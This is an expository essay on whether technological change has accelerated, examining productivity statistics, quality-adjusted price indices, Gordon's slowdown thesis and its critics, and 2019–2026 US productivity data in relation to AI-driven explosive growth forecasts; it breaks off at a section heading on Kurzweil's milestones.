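# Has Technological Change Accelerated? Productivity Statistics, Unmeasured Quality and the Case for Explosive Growth from AI

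## What acceleration means and how real growth is measured

Technological change is improvement in what people can make and do with the resources they have. Nobody observes it directly for a whole economy, so economists infer its pace from productivity statistics, which compare the goods and services an economy produces with the labour and other inputs used. By this measure, productivity in the United States and other rich countries grew fastest around the middle of the twentieth century and has grown more slowly since. That slowdown seems at odds with the arrival of computers, phones and AI systems in recent decades, and some economists suspect that the statistics miss a growing part of the improvement.

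The dispute matters for forecasts about AI. Some forecasters expect AI to bring explosive growth, meaning that total output would grow several times faster than in the past, often put at 20 or 30 percent a year. Such a jump would continue an existing trend if technological change has been accelerating without showing up in the statistics, but AI would have to reverse the trend if growth has really slowed.

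### Three claims about the pace of change

The best-known argument that technological change is accelerating comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so the rate of progress roughly doubles every decade. He expected the economy's underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every ten years too. If growth started at 3.5 percent a year, which he gave as the Federal Reserve's "speed limit" for safe growth, it would reach 7 percent around 2011, 14 percent around 2021 and 28 percent around 2031. Measured growth in the United States has been far below that path. Anyone who still holds the claim for the whole economy must argue either that the doubling has not yet arrived or that the statistics fail to capture it.

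People more often assume that growth is steady than argue for it. Gordon (2012) writes in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* that since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, economists have treated growth as a continuous process that will go on forever. Kurzweil similarly complained that official social security projections assumed a fixed growth rate for fifty years.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks that growth at the economic frontier (Britain until 1906, the United States afterwards) rose gradually after 1750, peaked in the mid-twentieth century and has slowed since. He thinks it slowed because many of the greatest inventions "could happen only once".

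Acceleration means a rise in the growth rate itself, which is easy to confuse with a high growth rate. An economy that grows by 3 percent every year adds more output each year than it did the year before, because the 3 percent applies to a larger total, but it is not accelerating. The table follows three invented economies that all start with an output of 100.

| Path | Yearly growth in each of four decades | Output after 10 years | After 20 | After 30 | After 40 |
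|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 134 | 181 | 243 | 326 |
| Accelerating | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 110 | 135 | 181 | 268 |
| Slowing | 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% | 148 | 199 | 242 | 268 |

The steady economy ends up richest without ever accelerating. The other two reach the same living standard after opposite histories, so comparing living standards only at the start and end would not distinguish them. A list of inventions made since 1980 has the same weakness. It shows that there was growth, but we would need a matching list for the forty years before 1980 to show acceleration.

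Kurzweil uses "acceleration" in both senses. In his simplest model of computing, power per dollar is multiplied by a constant factor each year. He calls these returns "accelerating", though by the stricter definition they are not, because the growth rate is constant. His fuller model adds growing expenditure on computers. The exponent in its formula grows with the square of time, so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year. This is much slower acceleration than the repeated doubling he describes in words.

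### From spending to productivity

Statisticians mostly start with data on spending and income, because businesses and households report these far more readily than quantities. They then divide spending by a price index, called a deflator, to get real output, which is the quantity of goods and services produced with price changes removed. In an example from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods* (2023), spending on a component is $14 and the price index is 112, with the reference year set at 100. Dividing $14 by 1.12 gives $12.50, the value of the same purchases at the reference year's prices. For small yearly changes, real growth is roughly the growth in spending minus the growth in the deflator, so if spending rises by 5 percent and the deflator by 2 percent, real output grows by about 3 percent.

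Measuring real growth is straightforward with one product. In the Bureau's example, shoppers buy 10 apples at $0.20 in the first year and 20 at $0.25 in the second, so spending rises by 150 percent, the price by 25 percent and the quantity by 100 percent. With a second product, the answer depends on which year's prices are used. If shoppers also buy 30 oranges at $0.10 in the first year and 20 at $0.20 in the second, the total quantity of fruit grows by 20 percent at the first year's prices but by 6 percent at the second year's. Since 1996 the Bureau has featured a compromise, the square root of the product of the two growth ratios, which gives 12.7 percent here. Measured real growth therefore depends partly on the method, even when prices are recorded correctly and the products themselves haven't changed.

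Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook chapter explains that the main American series cover the business sector and leave out government, households and non-profit institutions. Statisticians estimate output in the excluded sectors largely from what the workers earn, so measured productivity there tends to grow little or not at all, whatever the workers achieve.

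Output per hour can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to take that out: it is the growth of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Solow wrote output as Q = A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A stands for the state of technology. From this he derived

growth of A = growth of Q − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L),

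where the shares are the fractions of income that go to capital and to labour. Suppose that output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, and that capital receives 40 percent of income. Then TFP has grown by 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8 percent. Labour productivity has grown by 2 percent, and the other 1.2 points come from the larger amount of capital behind each hour of work. The Bureau also makes an allowance for changes in workers' skill and experience, which this example ignores.

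The residual includes all output growth that the other terms don't explain, so growth in A reflects more than technology, although Solow described it as technical change. Better management raises it, and so do economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital to more productive uses. The derivation also assumes perfectly competitive markets and constant returns to scale (twice the inputs, twice the output), and where those assumptions fail, the shares are the wrong weights. The residual also misses some of what new technology contributes, because the Bureau counts software and research as capital and so records part of that contribution as growth in an input. Moses Abramovitz wrote in 1956 that the apparent importance of productivity growth was "some sort of measure of our ignorance", a line that *An Integrated Input-Output Based Method of Total Factor Productivity Measurement* (Meade,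 2022) uses as an epigraph. TFP is still the usual proxy for technological change across a whole economy, mostly because there is no better one.

### When a product changes or disappears

All of these measures rely on the deflator, and its accuracy depends on how it handles products that change. The basic method is the matched comparison, in which a price collector returns to the same shop and records the price of exactly the same item. If a tin of soup cost $2.00 last month and costs $2.04 now, its price has risen by 2 percent.

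Price changes are harder to measure when an item is no longer sold. The National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002), citing data for 1995, put replacements at about 4 percent of the price quotations in the American consumer price index (CPI) each month, or about 30 percent a year. The collector looks for the closest substitute on sale, and an analyst then decides how much of the price difference reflects a change in quality and how much is inflation. This is called quality adjustment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* handbook chapter describes three ways to do it.

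If the old and new items are essentially the same, the analyst compares their prices directly. If they differ in ways the analyst can value, the analyst adjusts the comparison for the value of the difference. That value may be based on package size, the manufacturer's costs, or a hedonic model, which is a statistical regression of prices on product characteristics. A hedonic index uses such estimates of what each characteristic is worth to hold the characteristics constant over time.

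The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives two examples. In the first, a short-sleeved shirt of mixed fibre, priced at $20, is no longer available, and the price collector replaces it with a long-sleeved cotton one at $30. The regression implies that long sleeves and pure cotton together make a shirt worth about 49 percent more, so the old shirt would have cost $29.84 with those features. The index therefore records a rise of 16 cents instead of $10. In the second example, a 42-inch plasma set at $1,250 replaces a 27-inch television at $250. The model estimates that a set like the new one would have cost $1,345.02 the month before, so the index records a fall of 7.1 percent instead of a rise of 400 percent.

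When the analyst can neither compare the items nor value the difference, the Bureau fills in the missing price change by imputation, usually using similar products that stayed on sale. For cars, clothing and other goods sold in yearly or seasonal models, it often uses the price changes of other items that were replaced in the same month and that an analyst could compare or adjust.

Statisticians most easily miss quality improvements when they impute price changes. Suppose a $600 bicycle replaces one that also cost $600, but has better brakes and gears, for which buyers would pay another $60. The price of a given quality of bicycle has fallen by about 9 percent. If the analyst cannot value the improvements and instead imputes the price change from surviving bicycles, whose prices have not moved, the index shows no change. An index can also understate inflation. Producers often raise prices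 when they introduce a new model, as Matsumoto and Stockburger (2025) point out in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes*, and an index that treats the new model as a separate product misses the increase. Matsumoto and Stockburger call it a major misconception that hedonic adjustment always lowers measured inflation. Diewert, Greenlees and Hulten (2009), in *Introduction*, a survey of work on price indices, report a counterexample, in which a hedonic index for women's apparel in Sears catalogues rose faster than the matched comparison from the same catalogues.

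Entirely new goods raise a further problem, because they have no earlier price to match. They usually enter the CPI late. For most items the Bureau replaces its sample over four years, and a product that does not fit the existing categories can take longer. The index does not record any fall in the product's price before it enters. The line between a better good and a new one is also unclear. Diewert and colleagues give the example of the sport utility vehicle, which looks like an improved car among motor vehicles but like a new good within transport as a whole.

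### Why the bias has to grow

Suppose, then, that deflators do overstate inflation because they miss improvements in quality. Real growth is roughly the growth of spending minus the growth of the deflator, so if the deflator rises one point a year too fast, measured real growth comes out one point a year too low. Call the shortfall the growth bias:

true growth = measured growth + growth bias.

This holds for every period, so it holds for the difference between two periods:

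change in true growth = change in measured growth + change in growth bias.

Only the change in the bias appears in the second line. A bias that stays the same size, however large, drops out.

In the hypothetical example below, measured growth falls from 3 percent a year in an earlier period to 1.5 percent in a later one. Each row makes a different assumption about the bias, in percentage points a year.

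| Bias, earlier | Bias, later | True growth, earlier | True growth, later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Correcting for a constant bias of one point raises growth in both periods and leaves the slowdown unchanged. To cancel the slowdown, the bias has to rise by 1.5 points, from 1.0 to 2.5, and to turn it into an acceleration, the bias has to rise by more. If statisticians have become better at quality adjustment, so that the bias has shrunk, the true slowdown is worse than measured. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, in *Does Growing Mismeasurement Explain Disappointing Growth?*, apply the same test to the American slowdown after 2004, which mismeasurement can explain only if growth is now mismeasured by more than it was before.

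Much of the argument about hidden progress does not show that growth has accelerated. Kurzweil argues that official figures overstate inflation by at least 1 percent a year because they miss improvements in quality. If so, annual growth was higher than reported by the same point in every decade to which that estimate applies. Supporting a law of accelerating returns would require a second estimate showing that the bias was smaller in an earlier period.

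Improvements in how prices are measured make it harder to compare real growth over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not revise past values of the official CPI when it adopts new methods, as Matsumoto and Stockburger warn, although it publishes a separate research series that estimates how some of the changes would have affected earlier years. When the Bureau removes part of an upward bias, spending deflated by the official index will therefore appear to grow faster from that date, even if the economy has not changed.

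### How much one product can matter

Stories about mismeasurement usually concern a single product, such as a phone that has replaced a camera and a shelf of maps. To find out what such a product does to the total, one needs its weight. A basic price index, as the National Academies' *Conceptual Foundations for Price and Cost-of-Living Indexes* chapter sets out, is an average of the price changes of individual goods, with each good weighted by its share of spending. An error in one price change therefore passes into the average in proportion to that share:

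effect on the total ≈ share of spending × error in the product's price change.

If a product takes 2 percent of spending and the index overstates its price change by 10 points a year, measured overall inflation is only 0.2 points too high. To produce the extra 1.5 points of bias in the example above, products with errors of 10 points a year would have to gain another 15 percent of all spending. Alternatively, the annual error in a group of products with a steady 5 percent share would have to be 30 points larger.

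So the bias can rise because the errors get bigger or because spending moves towards products that statisticians measure badly, and an estimate has to account for both. *Measuring Consumer Inflation in a Digital Economy* (2019), an OECD working paper, does this for products that digital technology has affected or may have affected. It multiplies the maximum plausible error for each product by the product's weight in household spending. The combined weight of these products fell from about 35 percent in 2005 to 32 percent in 2015, which alone would have slightly reduced the potential bias.

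The rule is rough, and for GDP the right share is often smaller than the share in household budgets, because consumers' purchases are only part of GDP. If a country imports all its phones, a better price index for phones raises both real consumption and real imports, so domestic output barely changes. Similarly, correcting the price of something that one firm sells to another raises both the seller's output and the buyer's inputs, which offset each other in GDP. When the product is a machine, the correction makes both output and capital grow faster, so TFP growth rises by less than output growth.

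### Output is not welfare

Households spend nothing on a free service, so the share rule gives it no weight in the index, however much they value it. This is consistent with the purpose of GDP, which is to measure production, mostly for the market. In *Production and Welfare*, Jorgenson (2017) attributes the widespread misuse of GDP as a measure of welfare to the lack of any welfare measure in the national accounts.

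Economists disagree about how much harm the substitution does. Hulten and Nakamura (*Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, 2022) call GDP indispensable for policy but do not find it a persuasive indicator of individual wellbeing. Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner are more favourable, finding that changes in real GDP track changes in economic wellbeing reasonably well, with the important exception of nonmarket activities (as summarised in Brookings' *GDP as a Measure of Economic Well-Being*).

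Whether real growth figures include gains in welfare depends partly on the price index used as the deflator. A cost-of-goods index tracks the price of a fixed basket. A cost-of-living index, which is the target for the American CPI, tracks the cost of maintaining a fixed standard of living. In principle, then, the CPI should fall when a new good makes people better off for the same money. It would then capture consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they did pay. Diewert and colleagues note that in practice the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves this gain out because it considers the estimation techniques too immature for a large monthly index. Two economists can therefore agree on every fact about a new product and still disagree about whether the index is biased, because one is judging it as a cost-of-goods index and the other as a cost-of-living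 index.

A claim that welfare has accelerated while GDP has not must pass the same test as a claim about bias. The gap between welfare and output can hide an acceleration only if it is wider now than in the past and growing faster. GDP leaves out free maps and messages today, but it also left out earlier improvements. The arrival of running water in American homes, which Gordon ranks above every other event in the liberation of women, ended the daily hauling of water by hand, unpaid work that GDP had never counted.

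## Productivity growth since 1870 and the case that the great inventions are past

Estimates of world output going back thousands of years seem to show growth speeding up. American statistics, which rest on far stronger evidence, show productivity growth rising until the middle of the twentieth century and then falling. Both could be right because they cover such different spans of time.

### World output over thousands of years

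Angus Maddison, who reconstructed national accounts for past centuries, estimated in *The World Economy* (2001) that world output grew by about 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 2.1 percent between 1870 and 1913, and 4.9 percent between 1950 and 1973. After 1973 growth slowed to about 3 percent.

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a reason for the long acceleration. Everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a larger population should produce more ideas without diluting the benefit of each. Kremer also assumed that for most of history better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. Technology then grows in proportion to population, population keeps pace with technology, and

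growth rate of population = k × population,

where k is a constant. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. Under steady exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, but here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the formula reaches infinity after 2,000 years.

In Kremer's figures, world population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 900 million in 1800 and 3 billion in 1960. Average growth over those three intervals was about 0.04, 0.09 and 0.8 percent a year, so growth rose along with population. Kremer also compared five regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people means more invention, the largest landmass should have been the most advanced by 1500,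 and technology and population density did roughly follow land area. But five cases are few, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

The formula stopped working in the 1960s, when population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year. The rate has more than halved since, because richer families had fewer children.

David Roodman (2020) applied the same idea to output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He fitted a hyperbolic curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and the central projection reached infinity around 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, but also as a reason to take explosive growth seriously. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the curve implies.

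Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too unreliable to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a long stretch of slow growth that ended with the Industrial Revolution. Nobody counted most of the world's people before modern times, and the output estimates for those centuries are mostly population guesses multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence.

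Kremer's own series supports the objection. It implies population growth of about 0.07 percent a year from 5000 BC to AD 1, and about 0.06 percent from AD 1 to 1500. Growth was much slower before 5000 BC and much faster after 1500. The figures could therefore reflect two jumps, one with farming and one with industry, and no acceleration in the 6,500 years between them.

The two readings have different implications for forecasts about AI. If growth has followed a hyperbolic path, the past half-century looks like an interruption of a very old pattern that could resume. If growth has moved in jumps, there are one or two precedents for a large rise in the growth rate, but they give no basis for predicting when the next would come.

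### American productivity by period

Gordon's later book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), extends the American figures back to 1870. The table gives his averages in percent per year.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8 | 0.5 (from 1890) |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Output per hour doubles in 25 years if it grows 2.8 percent a year, and in 44 years if it grows 1.6 percent. TFP growth fell after 1970 by about as much as growth in output per hour did, so a shortage of new equipment cannot explain the slowdown.

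The exact date of the peak is less certain. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century, while Gordon's figures also show very fast TFP growth in the 1940s. Depression and war make productivity hard to measure in both decades. Idle factories lower measured productivity, and the government controlled many prices during the war, which makes the deflators doubtful. Averaging over fifty years reduces much of this distortion, and the difference from the periods before and after is large.

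One revival has interrupted the slowdown since 1970. Gordon puts TFP growth at 0.6 percent a year from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 percent from 1994 to 2004, when firms were adopting computers and the internet, and 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014. Data from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco show a stronger revival. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026) reports that, in these data, TFP grew by 2 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and output per hour by 3.3 percent. Part of the gap arises because Gordon includes government and other services whose measured productivity barely grows, while the San Francisco Fed counts only business. Both series show the revival ending in the mid-2000s. Economists have tested whether mismeasurement could account for this second slowdown.

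Other rich countries had a similar peak, but later. In *Productivity Trends in Advanced Countries between 1890 and 2012*, Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat (2016) assembled comparable series for thirteen economies and found two waves of productivity growth. They connect the first, larger wave with electricity, the combustion engine and other technologies of the late nineteenth century. It reached the United States between the wars and Europe and Japan mostly after 1945. The second wave came with computers, and was clear in the United States but weak or absent in much of continental Europe.

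France, Germany and Japan grew very fast after the war, but they were adopting methods that American firms already used, so their growth is weak evidence of the speed of invention. It had to slow as they caught up. Their figures are more useful for explaining the slowdown since the mid-2000s. Growth has been weak almost everywhere in that period, under quite different tax systems and labour laws, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to American policy.

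### Gordon's case that the great inventions are past

Gordon attributes the hump in American productivity growth to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century. He counts three industrial revolutions. The first, between about 1750 and 1830, brought steam power, cotton spinning and railways. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electric light and motors, the internal combustion engine, running water with indoor plumbing, and new chemicals and means of communication. The third, which began around 1960, brought computers, the web and mobile phones. He points out that in the last three months of 1879 Thomas Edison made a working light bulb, Karl Benz a working engine and David Edward Hughes a wireless transmission.

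The second revolution mattered most, in his view, because it changed nearly every part of life at once, and its effects took about a century to work through. Air conditioning, motorways and jet airliners came from developing the original inventions further. By about 1970 most of that work was complete, and productivity growth fell. Computers produced a second surge in productivity growth, but it lasted only about a decade and was mostly confined to information, communication and entertainment.

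Many of the gains came from changes that could happen only once, and these raised growth only while they were under way. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, but airliners have flown no faster since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Central heating and air conditioning made indoor temperatures comfortable all year, leaving no room for further improvement. The United States went from mostly rural to mostly urban, and women moved into paid work in large numbers.

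Gordon often asks audiences to choose between two packages. One contains everything invented up to 2002, including running water and indoor toilets. The other adds everything invented in the following ten years, but takes away the water and the toilets. Nearly everyone keeps the plumbing. This is weak evidence about the pace of change, because it compares ten years of inventions with a technology that took several decades to spread through American homes. A fair comparison would be between plumbing and several decades of recent inventions.

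He also lists headwinds that would hold growth down even if innovation continued as before. In 2012 he named six: an ageing population, stalled gains in education, rising inequality, competition from low-wage countries, the cost of dealing with climate change and energy limits, and household and government debt. After subtracting an allowance for each, he suggested that consumption per person for the bottom 99 percent of Americans might grow by less than half a percent a year for decades. Most of these headwinds concern how much people work or how income is divided, and all of them could be as strong as he expects without technological progress slowing.

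He forecast that output per hour would grow 1.2 percent a year between 2015 and 2040, and so far it has grown faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026. That series covers only nonfarm business, where measured productivity grows faster than in the economy as a whole, so the true margin over his forecast is less than 0.9 percentage points.

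Gordon does not think that correcting for mismeasurement would make recent growth compare better with earlier growth, because he believes the statistics missed even more before 1970. His favourite example is the car. Henry Ford cut the price of the Model T from around $900 in 1910 to less than $300 in 1923, but cars entered the American consumer price index only in 1935, so the index missed the whole fall. It also gave little or no credit for the switch from gas lamps to electric light, which William Nordhaus's study of lighting measures directly. The statistics missed gains in health as well. American infant deaths fell from about 100 per 1,000 births in 1915 to about 29 in 1950. Even a fall to zero from there would be less than half as large.

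If Gordon is correct, official statistics understate growth by less than they used to, and the true slowdown is worse than the measured one. But his evidence is a collection of striking cases, and someone arguing the opposite could collect cases from recent decades. His health example also counts welfare that GDP was never meant to include. Settling the question requires estimates of the bias that use the same method for both periods and are weighted by spending.

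### Replies to Gordon

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, objects that a list of past inventions cannot show what remains to be found. In *Secular Stagnation? Not in Your Life* (2014) and other writings, he argues that progress depends on the tools available to scientists. Seventeenth-century experiments with barometers and vacuum pumps showed that air has weight, and engineers used that knowledge to build the first steam engines. Better microscopes later helped establish that germs cause disease. Scientists now have computers, lasers and cheap gene sequencing, tools far more powerful than anything available in 1900. Mokyr argues that even if people have already made the easiest discoveries, better tools keep bringing harder ones within reach.

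AI gives his argument some new support. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board, think that AI tools already speed up research. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to the coding tools that AI researchers use in their own work. But better tools may also cost more to build, and there is evidence that each researcher now contributes less to growth than in the past. Better tools could therefore keep growth from falling further without making it accelerate.

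In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee reject the idea that inventions get used up. They see innovation as the recombination of things that already exist. The navigation app Waze combined satellite positioning, smartphones and social networks, none of which its makers invented, and Waze can itself become part of a later invention. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and 200 can form 19,900.

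Most of those pairs are worthless, however, and somebody has to find the good ones. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the theory in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) and concluded that the capacity to develop ideas, rather than the supply of them, would eventually limit growth. Recombination therefore answers Gordon's claim that ideas are running out, but leaves open how fast people can turn them into products. If AI could do much of the sorting and testing, it would loosen that limit.

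Another reply is that the productivity figures are right, but the gains from new technology take time to arrive. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David studied why electricity took so long to raise productivity in American factories. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power used in manufacturing. Steam-driven factories had been several storeys high, with machines crowded around shafts and belts that carried power from one large engine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved a little fuel. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and built single-storey plants arranged around the flow of work, and this mostly had to wait until old buildings wore out. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power station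 opened.

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, takes a similar view of AI, saying in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that "transformations take time."

Gordon can reply that computers have already had their delay, from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and their payoff, in the decade after. The electrical era makes that reply less secure. In *Will History Repeat Itself?*, Chad Syverson (2013) compared American labour productivity during electrification and the computer age, and found that the earlier era had two bursts of growth with a slow stretch in between. The weak decade after 2004 could have been a similar pause. However, the argument from lags fits almost any record so far, because it includes no date by which growth should pick up.

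### The figures to late 2026

Productivity growth has picked up since Gordon's book appeared. The table compares recent American averages with earlier ones, using two official sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) covers private nonfarm business. Li's figures cover the business sector and exclude estimated changes in utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours firms run their equipment.

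| Source | Period | Output per hour, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| | 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| | 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| | 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Li | 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| | 2005–22 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

On both measures, output per hour has grown much faster than it did in the 2010s, but more slowly than during the computer boom or the fifty years before 1970. In nonfarm business, growth has averaged 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

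US productivity grew strongly in the latest quarter, the third of 2026. The first official estimate, published in early November, put growth in nonfarm output per hour at an annual rate of 3.6 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Statisticians then raised their estimate of GDP growth in the quarter to 4.3 percent, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The productivity growth estimates were revised up on 8 December, to 4.9 percent for the quarter and 2.4 percent for the year (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026).

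An annual rate of 4.9 percent means that output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent during the three months. Half of the year's growth therefore came in a single quarter.

TFP growth has been less impressive. In the official annual series, it was 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Output per hour grew by 2.2 percent in 2025, of which TFP accounted for 0.8 points, extra capital per hour for 0.9, and a more skilled or experienced workforce for 0.4, with a small remainder from rounding. In the San Francisco Fed's breakdown, technology plays an even smaller part in the pickup. Output per hour has grown a full point faster since 2023 than in 2005–22, and only 0.2 points of that comes from TFP. Capital and utilisation together account for more than half.

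The distinction matters because utilisation cannot rise forever. A factory can get more from its machines by adding shifts, but only until it runs around the clock. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* data, ordinary TFP rose by 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, while utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 percent. In the first half of 2026, the adjusted series fell at an annual rate of more than 2 percent. This does not establish that technology went backwards, because the Fed estimates utilisation indirectly and any errors carry over into adjusted TFP. Still, adjusted TFP is the official series that comes closest to measuring technological change, and it showed no sign of a boom up to mid-2026.

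### How much of the pickup is due to AI

Carollo and colleagues, whose analysis dates mostly from June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting effects later, because AI has the features of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, prompts other inventions and keeps improving.

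Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sees slightly more in the later data. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026), he says he believes that AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". So far he finds a clearer effect on demand. Companies are spending about 2.5 percent of GDP on data centres and their equipment, and share prices have risen, which encourages households to spend. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, and the buildout and the stock market together by about 0.6 percent. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment.

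Those are increases in the level of GDP, spread over about two years, so they could explain only a few tenths of a point of annual growth. They also matter for the utilisation figures, because when demand rises and firms hire slowly, existing staff and machines do more, and output per hour goes up without any new technology. Hiring has been slow. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace, in *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), that growth in the labour force and in total hours has weakened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates hours from several surveys, and any error in the growth of hours produces an equal and opposite error in labour productivity growth.

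Industry data offer another way to look for AI's effects, which should appear first where firms use it most. Li reports that adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024–25 than before the pandemic. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed find that industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution to total productivity growth. A small group of industries produced most of the gains. Firms may also adopt AI because they are already well run and growing, so the association between adoption and productivity growth may overstate AI's effect.

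Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, also expects the eventual gains to disappoint. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that an AI system's output, unlike a spreadsheet's arithmetic, can be convincing but wrong, so somebody competent has to check it. In a large study of customer support, where checking is easy, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent. In a trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers working on their own software took about 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

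The trial used tools from early 2025, and models can now complete much longer programming tasks, so the time it measured is a poor guide to the present. The need to check AI's work may last longer, particularly in law, medicine and finance, where someone is held responsible for mistakes. How much this need slows adoption depends on whether AI becomes reliable enough, or good enough at checking its own work, for firms to stop paying people to check it.

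### Why a few quarters cannot establish a new trend

Quarterly productivity growth varies far more than its trend. Between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, the annual rate for the business sector ranged from −1.0 percent to 5.2 percent, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2 points. If we assume for simplicity that each quarter's deviation is independent of the others, the average of n quarters has a standard error of about 2/√n points. Over four quarters that is one point, as large as the difference between the slow growth of 2005–22 and the faster growth since. A common minimum for taking a difference seriously is twice the standard error, which for a one-point difference requires sixteen quarters, or four years, of data.

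By this rough test, the pickup in labour productivity is borderline convincing, but the rise in TFP growth is far from convincing. If TFP is about as volatile as labour productivity, it would take 400 quarters of data to establish a difference of 0.2 points.

The test is also too easy to pass, because people choose the starting date after looking at the data. Productivity fell in 2022, and an average that begins just afterwards includes the recovery from that fall.

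Revisions add more doubt. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first estimated productivity growth in the final quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent in March, but had lowered the figure to 1.6 percent by August. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent. Revisions of this size to a single quarter are larger than many of the differences in trend that economists argue about.

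The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes productivity alternates between long spells of high and low growth. It estimates the probability that the economy was in a high-growth spell at the end of 2025 at about 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. The Fed's economists also ran the model using data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was well under way. The results were similarly mixed, with labour productivity more encouraging than TFP. When they included later data, the model clearly identified the same years as the start of a high-growth spell.

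They take some encouragement from the resemblance. But a model that gave an uncertain reading before one boom could give the same reading before a disappointment, and the United States had a disappointment recently. Output per hour rose by more than 3 percent in both 2009 and 2010, as firms that had laid off workers in the recession increased production without rehiring them. In 2011 it hardly grew, and the decade of slow growth continued.

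## Direct measures of technology: computing costs, patents and research effort

Productivity figures depend on deflators and change with hiring and demand as well as technology, so some researchers try to measure technology directly. They count how many calculations a dollar buys, how often later inventors build on a patent, or how many scientists it takes to keep a product improving. Each measure covers only part of technology, so the result depends heavily on which part the researcher chose.

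### Kurzweil's milestones

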